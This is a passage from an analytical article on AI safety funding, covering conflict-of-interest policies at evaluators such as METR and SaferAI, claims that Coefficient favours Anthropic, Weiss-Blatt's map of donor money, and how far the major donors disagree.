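| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | No rule reported | No published policy |

Epoch AI's openness to funding is easier to defend than it looks, because it mostly measures trends in AI, such as how much computing power companies use, and other researchers can check its numbers. METR judges whether a particular model is dangerous, which involves more discretion and matters more to the model's developer. METR told the publication Transformer that it had turned down donations to stay impartial and be seen as impartial.

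Even METR's published rule has gaps. It does not rule out donations from a junior engineer with no part in risk decisions, and it does not mention foundations that own AI shares, which is Bass's complaint. He argues that METR cannot risk hurting Anthropic because METR's funders would lose money, and he concludes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". That goes much too far, because a foundation that owns shares is not the company, Anthropic can't tell it to cancel a grant, and Bass has not shown that the foundation owns the shares at all. But his weaker point is fair. If a funder's endowment is mostly one company's stock, its grantees should disclose this when they assess that company, as an academic would in a medical journal.

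SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how well AI companies manage risk, gets most of its money from Tallinn. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The article treats three downgrades in SaferAI's ratings as a sign that it is not simply being friendly, but still objects to the arrangement. Publishing a policy would take SaferAI little effort, and readers could then judge the ratings for themselves.

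Donors can change a field by giving more to the groups whose conclusions they like, and this is probably a bigger danger than direct pressure. Suppose two honest evaluators each start with $5 million a year. One produces tests that AI companies can use, and its income grows 40 percent a year. The other keeps concluding that the companies should stop, and its income grows 10 percent a year. After five years, the first has about $27 million a year and the second about $8 million. Nobody has lied or asked anyone to soften a report, but the first group now has more than three-quarters of the money and employs most of the experts whom journalists and governments call.

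It is hard to say whether Anthropic's money will have this effect, because so little of it has arrived. The employees don't all think alike, and some may well pay for criticism of their employer. Transformer said it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, which all campaign against the companies' plans, would receive little. It also expected lobbyists for less regulation to be disappointed, so the likely bias is towards work that makes careful AI development look possible.

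### PauseAI US's complaint about Coefficient

Holly Elmore says this bias already exists, and that Coefficient won't fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her organisation holds protests and lobbies to halt the development of more powerful AI.

Coefficient does not appear to have answered her directly. Its staff have said more generally that they turn down the vast majority of the opportunities they see, for many different reasons, and that no one can infer the reason from a refusal alone. An applicant therefore can't tell from a refusal whether a conflict of interest played a part.

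Her suspicion is understandable given Coefficient's ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company, and Karnofsky works there and is married to its president. Coefficient also stopped making large grants after 2020 to MIRI, which also wants a halt to advanced AI development.

But MIRI is weaker evidence for Elmore's view than it seems. Open Philanthropy expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research when it first gave MIRI a grant in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Coefficient may also think that street protests don't work, or that they make it harder for its other grantees to talk to governments. And Moskovitz seems unlikely to be protecting Anthropic's interests, since he said in the statement that Jacobine reposted that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

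Coefficient's support for Redwood is weak evidence for either side. Redwood investigated an accident at OpenAI, and a funder who wanted to help Anthropic would gladly pay for that. A large Coefficient grant to a group that seeks binding limits on Anthropic in particular would be better evidence against Elmore. Without one, her accusation is hard to rule out, though a sincere disagreement about tactics seems the likelier explanation.

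### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and the media, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a small circle of effective altruist donors has paid for much of the public alarm about AI. In 2025 she traced more than $1 billion to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Open Philanthropy objected, Fortune (2025) reported. In a map published in October 2026, Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion, about 71 percent of it from Coefficient.

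The 71 percent is believable because it is close to the 72 percent that Manifund's figures give for 2025. It is worth taking seriously for anyone worried about the field's dependence on one funder.

The $2.879 billion is harder to interpret, partly because some of it is a projection. Coefficient expects to make about $1 billion of AI grants with Good Ventures' money in 2026 alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If the map includes all of that, it makes up about half of the $2.04 billion attributed to Coefficient. The total also combines money given for different purposes. A professor who studies why models learn the wrong goals and a group that lobbies for a moratorium may both work on "existential risk", but only the group is trying to change public opinion. Anyone making such a map also has to avoid counting a dollar twice when it passes through an intermediary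 such as Longview, and has to decide how to treat Future Fund grants that never arrived or that FTX's creditors took back.

The map attributes about $835 million to all the other donors together. Buterin's gift to FLI, worth $665.8 million on paper, and the roughly $152 million of grants that SFF has organised already add up to $818 million. Weiss-Blatt must therefore either value Buterin's gift at less than its paper price or leave out nearly everyone else. The Anthropic cofounders' pledge, at the listing price, is 39 times the total for her whole map. Most donations through donor-advised funds will also be missing.

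Critics can reach very different totals by changing which money they count. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article by Lydia Moynihan about a Bull Moose Project report, which says that a tight network around Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. At their 2025 pace, Manifund's funders would need more than ten years to give $5.9 billion to AI safety, and they gave much less in earlier years. The figure must therefore include a lot of other spending, quite possibly Coefficient's grants for global health. The $37.8 billion exactly matches Transformer's March calculation of the Anthropic cofounders' pledge. That money isn't Coefficient's, and the cofounders have not promised it to AI safety.

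Neither total shows that the recipients coordinate. If one funder provides 71 percent of a field's money, two dollars picked at random have a 50 percent chance of both coming from that funder, whether or not the recipients coordinate. Most American medical researchers depend on the National Institutes of Health, and they often disagree with each other. Evidence of coordination would include a grant that required a particular message, or funders who agreed in advance on which groups to support.

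The donors coordinate some of their grants, mostly in public. Moskovitz and Tallinn now jointly fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and Lightcone Commons, several of the same evaluators advise more than one fund, and Coefficient says it is advising dozens of other AI safety funders. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that the donors coordinate what their grantees say about AI.

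Bass's version of the theory is stronger and harder to test. He describes a loop in which Anthropic's growth funds warnings about AI, and the warnings make Anthropic's models seem more powerful. He counts Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, as a product of that loop. If public opposition to Anthropic counts as help for Anthropic, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would prove him wrong. Elmore and Bass can both be right about Coefficient only if it funds alarm about AI while withholding money from the people who are most alarmed.

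### How far the donors disagree

The best argument against treating the donors as a single bloc is that they disagree about the field's most important question, whether companies should keep building more powerful systems. Tallinn wants a halt to training, FLI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Moskovitz wants the companies to slow down. Anthropic's cofounders think careful developers should stay at the frontier.

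Their politics differ too. Moskovitz is one of the Democratic Party's biggest donors. Tallinn praised a decision by the Trump administration and funds a right-of-centre think tank through SFF. Buterin's gift made FLI's political campaigning possible, but he objects to much of it.

They now disagree most sharply about Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company before its listing. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day the shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Members of a secretly coordinated network would have had good reason to keep these disagreements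 quiet until they could sell their shares.

These disagreements help applicants, because a group that Anthropic's employees dislike may appeal to Tallinn, and one that Tallinn finds too timid may appeal to Coefficient. They don't guarantee that every good critic of Anthropic will get funded, as PauseAI US has found with Coefficient, but they make it much less likely that every funding decision will depend on one set of opinions.

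Having donors with different views does not protect against a crash in a stock they all hold. By 28 November, nine days after trading began, Anthropic's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Tallinn thinks the company should stop training new models and Dario Amodei runs it, but the fall reduced how much both of them can give.
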